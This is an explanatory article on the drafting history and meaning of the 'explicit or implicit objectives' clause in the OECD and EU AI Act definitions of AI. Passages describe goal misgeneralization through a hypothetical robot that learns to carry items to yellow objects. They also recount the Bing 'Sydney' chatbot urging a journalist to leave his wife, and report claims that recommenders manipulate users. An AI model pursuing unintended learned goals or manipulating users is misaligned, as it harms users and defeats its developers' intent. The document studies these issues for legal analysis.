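# The "explicit or implicit objectives" clause in the OECD and EU AI Act definitions of an AI system

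## What the clause says and what an objective can be

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a definition of an "AI system" that governments use when they write rules on artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted most of its wording in the AI Act, which regulates how companies and public bodies develop, sell and use AI in the EU. Both texts define an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, and does so "for explicit or implicit objectives". This clause replaced "human-defined objectives" in the OECD text in November 2023, which removed the requirement that the objectives come from people without specifying another source. Neither text defines an objective.

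### The two definitions

The OECD's definition is in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD Council revised the Recommendation on 8 November 2023, solely to update the definition, and again on 3 May 2024. The OECD lists "clarifying the objectives of an AI system" among the aims of the 2023 revision. The EU AI Act's definition is in Article 3(1), and the European Commission's *Article 3* page has the current text. The two definitions compare as follows, element by element.

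| Element | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | the same words |
| Autonomy | a second sentence: systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | inside the definition: "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | the same second sentence: it varies after deployment | the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
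| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | the same words |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same words |
| Outputs and their effect | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments" | the same words |

The Act follows the OECD definition word for word from the clause onwards, but before the clause it keeps the phrase "designed to operate", which the OECD's current text lacks. The phrase implies that somebody designed the system to run with some independence from people. It does not imply that somebody also designed the system's objectives, so reading "designed" that broadly requires a separate argument.

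Two sentences on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page deal with the clause. Recital 12 is one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the Act. The first sentence says that AI systems can operate "according to explicit defined objectives or to implicit objectives", where "defined" applies only to the explicit kind. The second says that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" of that system in a specific context. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, intends it. So "objective" in the clause cannot simply mean the provider's intended use.

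The second sentence adds little to that. Its phrase "the objectives of the AI system" does not show whose objectives they are, because the same sentence refers to "the intended purpose of the AI system", and that purpose is the provider's by definition. The recital also describes machine learning methods that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives", which is closer to how an engineer would use the word.

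### What weight each text carries

Article 3(1) is binding law in every member state, and the Act's rules on AI systems do not apply to a system that does not meet the definition. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, call the definition the entry point for most of the Act's obligations. They find it vague, but they object to the words on inference, "infer how to generate outputs", and not to the objectives clause.

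A recital has less weight than an article because it creates no duties and cannot override the articles. But authorities and courts read the articles in light of the recitals, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act. Recitals matter a good deal when an article is as brief as Article 3(1) is on objectives.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which Article 96 of the Act requires it to write, divide the definition into seven elements. Objectives are the fourth, and the guidelines treat them as internal to the system. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version on 29 July 2025. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice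 of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that follows them therefore has a good argument to put to a regulator, but a court could still rule against it.

The OECD's texts are outside this hierarchy because they are not EU law. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment to promote its principles, and it carries no penalties. The explanatory memorandum on the revised definition, which the OECD (2024) published on 5 March 2024, accompanies the Recommendation but is not part of it. Both texts are indirectly relevant to the Act, because Recital 12 says that the Act's definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The Commission's guidelines also cite the memorandum, in a footnote on the phases of a system's life. A judge could therefore consult the memorandum to understand the words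 that the Act borrowed, but would not have to follow it.

So far no judge in Luxembourg, where the Court sits, has had to choose. The Court has not ruled on Article 3(1), and the references that have reached it under the Act are about other provisions. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two, both centred on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Both came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria:

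- The CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) notice sets out seventeen questions from a dispute between a mobile operator and a customer over automatically generated invoices. "Article 3(1)" does appear among them, but each time it is Article 3(1) of a consumer-protection directive.
- In the second case two insurers are in dispute, and an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. The first of ten questions is whether such software is a "high-risk AI system". EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* page lists the case as pending.

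Software has to be an AI system before it can be a high-risk one, so the insurers' case could indirectly lead the Court to consider Article 3(1), but none of the ten questions concerns objectives. The Court dismissed a further Yettel reference as manifestly inadmissible by an order of 18 December 2025, without giving any interpretation (CJEU, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The best-known AI dispute now before the Court, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google over its Gemini chatbot, is about copyright. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), the advisory opinion issued on 3 November ahead of the judgment, sets out two copyright directives as the relevant EU law.

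The legislature has also kept the original wording of the definition in Article 3(1). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The law postpones duties for high-risk systems and adds two prohibitions. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of "safety component" in point 14 and adds two definitions of company size. The new point 14 depends partly on a component's intended purpose but does not mention objectives.

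### Training, loss and reward

The law contains the word "objectives" and two sentences explaining it. Understanding what the word could refer to in an actual machine requires a few terms from machine learning, the family of methods behind most current AI.

Engineers begin with a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, in many small steps, to improve a score that the engineers choose. The engineers do not choose the final values of the parameters, and they usually cannot tell from those values what the model will do in a situation that did not come up in training.

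A score that measures error is called a loss, and training lowers its average over the training examples. One of the Commission's examples in the guidelines is a spam filter that learns from e-mails which people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". A common loss for such a filter is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss on the e-mail is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The formula measures how well the filter's predictions match the labels, and has no term for anyone's wish to keep spam out of their inbox. Language models are first trained in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next word or piece of a word in a text, so nobody has to do any labelling.

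Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a score that depends on what the program does. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on how such training can go wrong, defines the reward as a function R: S × A → ℝ, which assigns a number to every pair of a state (the situation the program is in) and an action (what it does there). Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it collects. The guidelines mention a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error. Once training is over, the engineers can switch off the reward and the arm will go on grasping, because the policy does not need the reward to run.

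### Purpose, target and learned goal

Suppose a firm wants its orders shipped. It trains a robot to fetch items from shelves, and the training software gives the robot one point for each item it drops into the packing bin. Every bin in the training warehouse happens to be yellow. The robot gets very good at its job, but it has learned to carry items to anything yellow.

Three things in this story could be called an "objective". The designer's purpose is what the people who build or commission the system want it to achieve, here that orders get shipped. It would be recorded in contracts and meeting notes, and the robot's software may contain no trace of it. The training target is the quantity that training is set up to raise or lower, here the number of items in the bin. This target is written in the training code. The learned goal is an outcome that the trained system's behaviour tends to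 bring about across situations, whether or not anyone chose it. Here, items end up next to yellow things, an outcome that nobody knew about and so nobody documented.

While everything goes to plan the three are impossible to tell apart. Less convenient events separate them.

| What the robot does | Helps ship the order? | Earns a point under the training rule? | Fits the habit of heading for yellow? |
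|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the right item into a yellow bin | yes | yes | yes |
| Drops the wrong item into a yellow bin | no | yes | yes |
| Drops the right item into a grey bin | yes | yes | no |
| Leaves the right item on a yellow forklift | no | no | yes |

The second row can occur during training, and it shows a gap between what the firm wants and what it measures. The firm could close that gap with a reward that checks the item against the order. The last two rows require a grey bin or a yellow forklift, and the training warehouse had neither. Even a reward that perfectly matched what the firm wants would have given the same points to a robot that heads for bins and a robot that heads for yellow, as long as every bin was yellow and nothing else was.

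Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal other than the training reward. In the paper's example, an agent still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. *CoinRun* defines the idea more exactly. Let R be the true reward. The agent misgeneralizes if, for some other reward function R′, it behaves like a maximiser of R′ both in training and in the new environments, but like a maximiser of R only in training. In the warehouse, R counts items in bins and R′ counts items brought to yellow things.

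*CoinRun* calls R the "intended objective" and R′ the "behavioral objective". The first label is slightly imprecise for the warehouse because it combines what the firm wanted with what it rewarded. These can differ, as the second row of the table shows, and it is better to separate them when the question is about legal wording.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reward-trained systems to any kind of learning system, and warns that correct specifications are not enough for correct goals. It also adds the condition that the system must still be capable, in the new setting, of doing what its makers intended. The warehouse robot meets this condition, because carrying an item to a grey bin is no harder than carrying one to a yellow forklift. If the robot had merely frozen in front of the grey bin, an engineer would call it broken, and talk of a goal would add nothing.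 "Goal" in this sense describes a pattern in what the system does, whether or not the system wants anything.

Under the Act, this robot's intended purpose might be "moving picked goods in indoor warehouses", the wording in its maker's manual. That is a fourth item, and Recital 12 allows the robot's objectives to differ from it. The words "explicit" and "implicit" do little to identify which objectives the clause means. A reward written in code looks like an explicit objective, and a preference for yellow that nobody chose looks like an implicit one. But people have implicit objectives as well. The firm surely wants its robot not to crush the parcels or run into the staff, even if no contract mentions either. So the phrase "for explicit or implicit objectives" leaves unclear whether this robot's objective is the shipped orders, the items in the bin or the yellow things.

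## How "human-defined objectives" became "explicit or implicit objectives"

Under the older wording, "human-defined objectives", the warehouse robot's objective could be the shipped orders or the items in the bin, because people chose both, but probably not the yellow things. The Council of the European Union (the ministers of the member states) dropped "human-defined" in December 2022, the European Parliament in the first half of 2023, and the OECD in November 2023. The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" was in a Parliament draft by March 2023, eight months before the OECD adopted it, but the public record does not show who wrote it.

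| Date | Text | Words on objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Report of the OECD's expert group | "for a given set of Objectives" |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal, Article 3(1) and recital 6 | the same as the Recommendation |
| 6 December 2022 | Council position, Article 3(1) | "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" |
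| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position, Article 3(1) | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position, recital 6 | "explicit human-defined objectives or to implicit objectives" |
| 8 November 2023 | Revised OECD Recommendation | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| 2024 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | the same as the revised Recommendation |
| 2024 | AI Act, Recital 12 | "explicit defined objectives or to implicit objectives" |

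### From a textbook to the Commission's proposal

OECD countries began work on a definition in 2018, according to the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024). *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 official and technical documents, found that most later definitions in laws and standards descend from that work. It traces the OECD's ideas to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its environment and acts on it, and an "agent function" that maps what the agent has perceived to an action. The OECD's expert group kept this scheme and renamed its parts. In the group's report, an AI system takes input from sensors and, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs that can change the environment. The group's definition leaves open where the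 objectives come from.

The Recommendation that OECD countries adopted in May 2019 closed that gap by adding the word "human-defined". Sun and colleagues quote the expert group's wording but do not discuss the added word. The textbook is not an obvious source for it either. The philosopher Luciano Floridi notes that AI textbooks also use the phrase, but with a different meaning (Floridi (2023), in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*). In Russell and Norvig, on Floridi's reading, people use human-defined objectives to judge a system's behaviour from outside. In the legal texts, the objectives guide and constrain the system. The warehouse robot always has a human-defined objective in the textbook's sense, because the firm can go on counting shipped orders whatever the robot has learned. Whether it has one in the legal sense is doubtful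 once it starts delivering parcels to forklifts.

The Commission used the OECD's phrase twice in its 2021 proposal, in Article 3(1) and in recital 6. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, by the legal scholar Trincado Castán (2024), gives the fullest account of what happened next and treats the OECD's 2019 Recommendation as the main precedent for the proposal. Floridi suggests another source, a standard on AI terminology from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Work on the standard began in 2018, and its drafts already contained "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The two accounts are compatible, and on either one the Commission took over a phrase that was already in circulation. The phrase's presence in the proposal is therefore weak evidence that the Commission had thought hard about who defines a machine's objectives.

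### Early objections

Critics quickly noticed the word "human-defined". Verfassungsblog's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law*, a commentary on the proposal, asked whether the Act would cover software with a "computer-defined objective". On 27 October 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, raised the same concern in a letter to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, titled *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?*

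In the letter, ICCL objected to two parts of the phrase. It argued that "a given set of" objectives leaves out systems whose uses nobody has fixed in advance, such as GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model. It also argued that "human-defined" leaves out objectives that an AI system defines for itself or receives from another system. In ICCL's example, a person sets a self-driving car's destination, and the car's software defines further objectives on the road, such as avoiding collisions. ICCL therefore asked the Parliament to delete the whole phrase, including the word "objectives".

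Another 2021 contribution, a position paper on the Act by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes the same car differently. Trincado Castán cites it for the view that implicit objectives are goals embedded in a system's design. Driving from A to B is the explicit objective, and doing so without killing pedestrians or breaking traffic laws is implicit. For ICCL, the car's software had defined the objective of avoiding collisions. On the Berkeley view, that objective was part of the design, but the engineers had not stated it. Only ICCL's view implies that some objectives originate in the machine, but the Berkeley view is also a reason to drop "human-defined", since one can doubt whether people have "defined" a goal that they left unstated.

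### The Council's version

According to Sasdelli in *Artificial intelligence*, the Council adopted its negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022. Trincado Castán gives 25 November, the date of the Council document containing the text. Trincado Castán quotes the definition in full, with the words "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives", but later puts "set of defined objectives" in quotation marks. The full quotation is correct, and Floridi also reports that the Council referred simply to "objectives".

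Six months before the Parliament voted, the Council dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, and it put no other description of them in its place. It also changed the role of the objectives, making it larger than in the final Act. In the Council's version, the system infers how to achieve its objectives, so it must have some before it can infer how to achieve them. In the final Act, the system infers how to generate outputs, and it does this "for" the objectives. Floridi called the Council's phrase "infers how to achieve" confusing and "conceptually wrong".

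The Commission's proposal had made human-defined objectives a condition for being AI. The Council dropped that condition and added in recital 6 that a system which only executes rules "defined solely by natural persons" is not an AI system. Its stated aim was to separate AI from more classical software. Trincado Castán reports no separate reason for the deletion of "human-defined", and it may have been a by-product of rewriting the definition around inference.

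### The Parliament's version

*What's in a name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023) reported that in February 2023 the Parliament was still leaning towards a definition from the US standards agency NIST, which had adapted it from the OECD and ISO texts. A draft from the Parliament's negotiators dated 3 March 2023 contains the new phrase, "for explicit or implicit objectives", according to *A preview into the European Parliament's position on the EU's AI Act* (Inside Privacy, 2023), a law firm's summary of the amendments then under negotiation.

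The Parliament moved closer to the OECD's definition in most of the sentence, including "machine-based system", but away from it on objectives. People at the time nevertheless described the change as a move towards the OECD. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reported that several political groups and a number of sectoral organisations had asked for alignment with the OECD's definition. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* printed the two definitions one after the other, and the OECD's still had "human-defined objectives".

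The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The official record, which the European Parliament (2024) published with the Commission's proposal alongside, includes a new recital 6 with three statements about objectives:

- AI systems can operate according to "explicit human-defined objectives or to implicit objectives".
- A system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context.
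- A system's outputs "respond to the objectives of the system", on the basis of inputs from its environment.

The recital also justifies the new definition as a whole by the need to align with international organisations for legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance, but it gives no reason for changing the wording on objectives. The first statement presents the distinction between explicit and implicit objectives as a fact about AI systems and does not explain "implicit".

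### The OECD's version and its reasons

OECD delegates met about the revision from November 2022 to October 2023. The OECD adopted the new definition on 8 November 2023, on a proposal from its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Later that month, the OECD posted an explanation on its website with the old wording struck through. The revision removed "a given set of" and "human-defined", the two expressions that ICCL had criticized in 2021.

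According to the OECD's post, this edit was meant to reflect a "scientific consensus" that a system's objectives can be explicit, for example when a developer programs them in directly, or implicit, for example when they follow from rules that a person has specified or when the system "is capable of learning new objectives". The OECD cites no literature for the consensus, and a disclaimer under the post attributes the opinions in it to its authors alone. Even so, no EU text from the period explains the change in wording as directly.

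The OECD had broader reasons for updating the definition as a whole. It wanted the definition to stay technically accurate, to reflect new developments, especially generative AI, and to align broadly with rules then in preparation, "including in the European Union and Japan". Member countries had to finish a report on the Recommendation within five years of its adoption, and they agreed to update the definition "urgently" before completing that report. The EU's timetable makes the urgency understandable. The Commission, Council and Parliament were by then in trilogues, the negotiations that settle the final text of an EU law, and they reached a political agreement on 8 December, a month after the OECD's decision.

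It is less clear how far generative AI explains the new wording on objectives. In a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) compared the concept of an AI system in the Commission, Parliament and Council texts. One of them, Gabriele Mazzini, helped to draft the Act at the Commission. They argue that a definition captures generative AI if it lists "content" among a system's outputs. The 2021 proposal listed "content" alongside "human-defined objectives". If this argument is right, lawmakers could have covered chatbots and image generators without changing the wording on objectives.

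The OECD also argues in its explanation that nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a language model like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating text that people wrote and partly from people's feedback on its answers. If that is correct, a company could have argued under the old wording that ChatGPT has no "human-defined" objectives and so is not an AI system, regardless of which outputs the definition lists. A court might well have rejected that argument because people at the company chose the training data and the feedback, but the new wording rules it out.

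### Who took the phrase from whom

The two main accounts of the drafting differ on whether the phrase came from the OECD or the European Parliament. Sun and colleagues list "explicit or implicit objectives" among the OECD's "new additions", which the final Act then incorporated. Trincado Castán treats the phrase as already part of the Parliament's definition and reflected in the OECD's revision. The dates support Trincado Castán, since the Parliament's draft of March 2023 came first. They do not settle who wrote the words, because OECD delegates had been meeting since November 2022 and could have been circulating their own draft.

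The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Parliament's March draft also refers to "physical or virtual environments", where the OECD's 2019 text had "real or virtual", and the OECD made the same change in November. Two identical edits to one sentence suggest that one body copied from the other or that both worked from a common draft. An unpublished OECD draft would explain why the Parliament could describe its wording as alignment with international organisations when it differed from the only definition the OECD had published. However, the OECD's final text also has "infers", which was in the Council's version, and "content", which was in the Commission's and the Council's. This looks more like the OECD borrowing from the EU's drafts. Sun and colleagues call the overall relationship a "bidirectional feedback loop", and it is probably impossible to be more specific without the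 drafts.

Stuart Russell had links to several of these texts. He co-wrote the textbook that the 2019 definition drew on, and he founded the Berkeley centre whose 2021 paper Trincado Castán cites on implicit objectives. The Living Library, a site that republished the OECD's explanation, names him as an author of it. The distinction could have reached both the EU and the OECD through him, but nothing published shows that he proposed the clause to either.

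### The last deletion, in the recital

The trilogues kept the Parliament's phrase in Article 3(1), where it now matched the OECD's. In the recital, "explicit human-defined objectives" became "explicit defined objectives", an awkward phrase that reads as if someone deleted "human" from the earlier wording. The statement that outputs "respond to the objectives of the system" also disappeared.

The Parliament's version contrasted human-defined objectives with implicit ones, so a lawyer could have argued that implicit objectives are those that no human defined, or that explicit objectives, at least, must come from people. The final version, though only slightly different, no longer supports either argument. The negotiators may have wanted to allow for explicit objectives that one machine sets for another, or they may only have been bringing the recital into line with the article.

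### What the deletions show about intent

With "human-defined" deleted, a provider can no longer argue that its product falls outside the Act because no person defined the product's objectives. The deletion does not imply that the legislators thought objectives could come from a source other than people. Similarly, if a town taxes "boats with a registered owner" and later shortens this to "boats", the tax now covers boats without a registered owner, but the town has not declared that any boat is ownerless.

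The replacement words are somewhat better evidence, because somebody chose to add them. The OECD's reference to systems "capable of learning new objectives" shows that at least some of the people behind its revision were thinking of more than the unstated wishes of engineers. Yet a few months later, in *What is AI?*, the OECD quoted its own memorandum's statement that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human". The evidence for the EU is weaker still, because a member of the Parliament who voted for the definition to match the OECD's may have had no view on whether machines have goals.

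Writing during the trilogues, Floridi called the deletion of "human-defined" a mistake that "opens the door" to science-fiction scenarios in which AI systems have minds and selfish objectives of their own, and hoped that the final agreement would restore the older wording. But Floridi praised the Council for referring simply to "objectives", and the Council's text also omitted "human-defined". If that text was acceptable, the missing word cannot be the whole problem, and the objection has to rest on "explicit or implicit", a distinction that Floridi thought probably made no sense.

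## What the OECD meant by an implicit objective

The OECD's memorandum of March 2024 explains the distinction that Floridi doubted by dividing the objectives of AI systems into four categories: explicit and human-defined, implicit in rules, implicit in training data, and not fully known in advance. The OECD's post *What is AI?*, published with the memorandum, repeats the four with some rewording and presents them as examples that may overlap. Two of them use the word "implicit", in nearly opposite senses. A driving system's rules serve a purpose that its designers know but the system does not represent, whereas a language model may acquire something in training that no designer wrote down.

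### Explicit and human-defined

In the first category, the developer "encodes the objective directly into the system", for instance through an objective function, a formula that scores every possible result so that the program can rank them. For example, a van with three deliveries can make them in six possible orders. A route planner's objective function adds up the kilometres for each order, and the program picks the one with the smallest total. Anyone who reads the code can find the objective, and an engineer who changes the formula from kilometres to minutes may get a different route.

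For most of the field's history, this was the normal way to think about AI. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, calls it the "standard model", in which people build machines that achieve objectives, supply the objectives, and leave the rest to the machines. For example, programmers define checkmate and write a program that pursues it, or a driver types a destination into a navigation app. The phrase "human-defined objectives" was a good description of systems built this way.

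The OECD's examples of systems with explicit objectives include planning algorithms, game-playing systems, reinforcement learning systems and "simple classifiers". Classifiers fit this category less well than the others. A route planner uses its formula every time it chooses a route. A spam filter, which is a classifier, is trained with a formula called the loss, but the finished filter cannot calculate its loss on a new e-mail because that requires the correct label, which it does not have. The objective is explicit in the training code but absent from the finished product. The OECD counts both cases as explicit, which is harmless for spam filters but causes problems with language models.

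### Implicit in rules

The OECD's example of the second category is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The program checks whether the light is red and, if it is, stops the car, without comparing outcomes. The designers intended the rule to keep the car within the law and avoid accidents, but neither aim appears in the program. The OECD describes such objectives as "not explicit in the system".

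The difference matters when a rule stops serving its purpose. Suppose a traffic light fails and stays red at an empty junction. A car that has only the rule to stop at red lights will wait until somebody repairs the light. A car with an explicit objective function might assign a penalty of 1 to each minute of delay and 10,000 to a collision. If the estimated wait is another ten minutes, it will cross once it estimates the chance of a collision at below one in a thousand. Its designers would presumably want to add a penalty for breaking the law. The first car's designers may care just as much about delays and collisions, but their car cannot take either into account.

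The OECD's post of November 2023 had used a slightly different version of the example, in which self-driving systems follow the traffic rules that people programmed but do not "know" their implicit objective of protecting lives. In the later version, "compliance with the law" is itself an implicit objective. The car stops at red to obey the law, which helps to avoid accidents, which protects lives. The OECD does not specify how remote a purpose can be and still count as the system's objective. The second category does not clearly exclude even the manufacturer's aim of selling cars.

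Every objective in the chain is a designer's purpose, and so are the implicit objectives in the Berkeley centre's 2021 paper. If this were the only kind of implicit objective, the clause would mean only that designers do not write down all their purposes.

### Implicit in training data

In the OECD's third category, the "ultimate objective" comes from the training data and a system architecture that learns to emulate those data, rather than from the program. The example is a large language model that learns to imitate how people use language.

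The word "ultimate" is needed because a language model in training also has an explicit objective. *What is AI?* describes developers as giving language models the objective to "predict the next word". Suppose a sentence in the training data begins "These boots are completely" and the next word is "waterproof". By the same formula as for the spam filter, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives "waterproof" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Training that lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.11 has done what the developers set it up to do. But the loss does not depend on why someone wrote "waterproof". It would be the same for a shop selling boots, a hiker advising a friend, or a novelist inventing a dishonest salesman. The memorandum's second endnote is about this difference between predicting a word and the reason for writing it.

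The writers' reasons can still affect the model, because information about them improves prediction. Suppose half of the texts containing "These boots are completely" are advertisements and half are complaints. The advertisements continue with "waterproof" nine times in ten and "useless" one time in ten, and the complaints do the reverse. A model that ignores the kind of text can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that identifies the kind of text from earlier sentences can give the likelier word a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.11 nine times in ten and 2.30 one time in ten, for an average of about 0.33. Training therefore favours a model that responds to signs of what the writer is trying to do.

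Russell gave the senators a more ambitious version of this argument. Training a language model is a case of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy the behaviour of another intelligent system. Each word a person writes is a decision guided by higher-level goals, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry. Russell expects a model to learn these goals as "modes" of writing, much as a multilingual model learns separate modes for different languages. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to choose words that achieve the corresponding goal.

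Russell's main illustration is a conversation from February 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot declared its love for Roose, urged him to leave his wife, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes and programming languages. This persistence is harder to dismiss as a stray prediction than a single romantic sentence would be. But the conversation already contained pages of romantic text, and a model that predicts likely continuations will tend to produce more of it, so this one transcript cannot show whether the chatbot had an implicit objective.

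Such a goal might also be unstable. Russell points out that the goals a model acquires need not be consistent, and that it may try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A learned goal has to persist across situations, and a mode that changes with the user persists only partly, if at all. The case that training data can *contain* people's objectives is much stronger than the case that the trained model *has* them, and the heading "implicit in training data" strictly requires only the first.

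Russell's testimony is the fullest available account of the reasoning behind this category, though it is not an OECD text. He told the senators he worked "extensively with OECD and EU officials" on topics such as the definition of AI. Four months later, the OECD's post attributed ChatGPT's implicit objectives to "imitation learning from human-generated text", which is Russell's argument in brief. Digital Government Hub lists the post under Karine Perset, an OECD official, so Russell probably did not write it alone. Approving the definition did not mean that governments endorsed Russell's theory of modes.

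### Not fully known in advance

The fourth category is the only one whose title contains neither "explicit" nor "implicit". According to *What is AI?*, it covers systems that learn to help people "by learning more about their objectives through interactions". The OECD's example is a recommender system that gradually narrows down a model of each user's preferences.

A music service narrowing down a new listener's tastes might start with a probability of 0.5 that the listener is a jazz lover. If jazz lovers finish a jazz track 80 per cent of the time and other listeners 40 per cent, the probability rises to 0.67 after the listener finishes one jazz track, 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three. The developers decided from the start that the service should play what the listener likes, but they could not specify what this listener likes, so the service infers it from the tracks the listener finishes.

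In the OECD's sentence, "their objectives" means the objectives of the people the system helps, so the fourth category does not describe a machine that comes up with its own goals. In the testimony, Russell recommends a similar line of safety research, on systems that learn what people prefer instead of pursuing a fixed objective.

Recommenders are an awkward example of the fourth category because Russell also uses them to illustrate the opposite. Social media companies train their recommenders to maximise clicks or time spent on the platform, which is an explicit objective of the first kind. According to Russell, theoretical analysis and simulations suggest that these systems learn to change users so that their choices become more predictable, but the companies' secrecy has prevented large-scale experiments to test this. If he is right, a recommender can arrive at an accurate model of a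 user either by learning the user's tastes or by changing them to make them easier to predict. The wording of the fourth category fits both, although only learning the user's tastes is a way of helping the user.

### Reinforcement learning on both sides of the line

The OECD lists reinforcement learning systems under explicit objectives. But its fourth category includes recommenders that use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), and its November 2023 post lists RLHF as one of the two sources of ChatGPT's *implicit* objectives.

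A developer can write the reward for a chess program in one line, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody can do the same for a good answer to an arbitrary question. In RLHF, as Russell describes it, thousands of people instead rank possible answers by criteria such as accuracy and politeness, and the system learns a "quality metric" from the rankings. In a common version, a separate model scores each answer. If two scores differ by *d*, the model's predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), or about 0.88 when *d* is 2. Developers fit the scores to the rankings and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

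Training therefore has an explicit target, the score, and code that raises it. But no developer wrote down what earns a high score, which depends on parameters learned from the rankings. One can reasonably call the objective explicit because the score is a defined target, or implicit because the criteria behind it were never written down.

A system can have implicit sub-objectives even when someone has written out its reward in full. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) criticised the OECD's original definition, arguing that objectives are not always human-defined. It gave the example of reinforcement learning, where sub-goals can emerge under the objective that people set, so that the system follows that objective "in letter but not in spirit". The OECD later accepted part of this criticism in *What is AI?*, which acknowledges that some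 systems can develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes set objectives for other systems. It is therefore a mistake to classify a whole technique as having only explicit or only implicit objectives.

The warehouse robot is harder to classify. Its reward for items in the bin is explicit, and a rule that stops it near people would have the implicit objective of not injuring them. But its habit of heading for yellow fits none of the four categories. No one wrote a rule about yellow. The robot learned by trial and error, so it was not emulating anyone's data, and no user wants parcels on forklifts. The habit is also hard to call a "sub-objective" once it leads the robot away from the bin. The OECD offers the categories only as examples, so the clause may still cover such a habit, but the memorandum's explanation of "implicit" leaves out the kind of learned goal that safety researchers have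 studied most carefully.

### From "learning new objectives" to not knowing them

The OECD came closest to describing the robot in November 2023, when it referred to systems "capable of learning new objectives". Read naturally, this means that a system can acquire an objective that it did not have before and that nobody gave it. *What is AI?*, published a few months later, does not include the phrase and states instead that, with systems trained to emulate data, the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".

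The earlier post describes something new that comes into existence during training, whereas the later one describes objectives that are already present in text people wrote, but that the engineer doesn't know about. The fourth category is similar to the later account, since the system learns about the user's objectives. The revised account fits better with the memorandum's position that objectives always trace back to a human, which may be why the OECD changed it, though it has not given a reason. Both posts give only their authors' opinions, so the new wording may also reflect only a change of author.

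The later post did not resolve the tension in the word "implicit". The OECD's two main examples differ on almost every point that would matter to someone trying to identify a system's implicit objectives.

| | Driving rules: protecting lives | Language model: aims behind its training text |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the objective? | the designer | possibly nobody |
| Where does it come from? | the designer's reasons for writing the rules | the people who wrote the text |
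| If it had been different, but the rules or the training method had stayed the same, would the system behave differently? | no | probably |
| How could an investigator find it? | ask the designer, or read the design documents | study the training data and the system's behaviour |

The third row shows the contrast most clearly. If the designers had written the red-light rule only to avoid fines, the car would stop at the same lights. If the people who wrote the training text had been trying to sell things far more often, they would have written different sentences, and the model would have learned from those. An implicit objective behind a rule explains why people built the machine as they did, while one behind the training text may help explain what the machine does.

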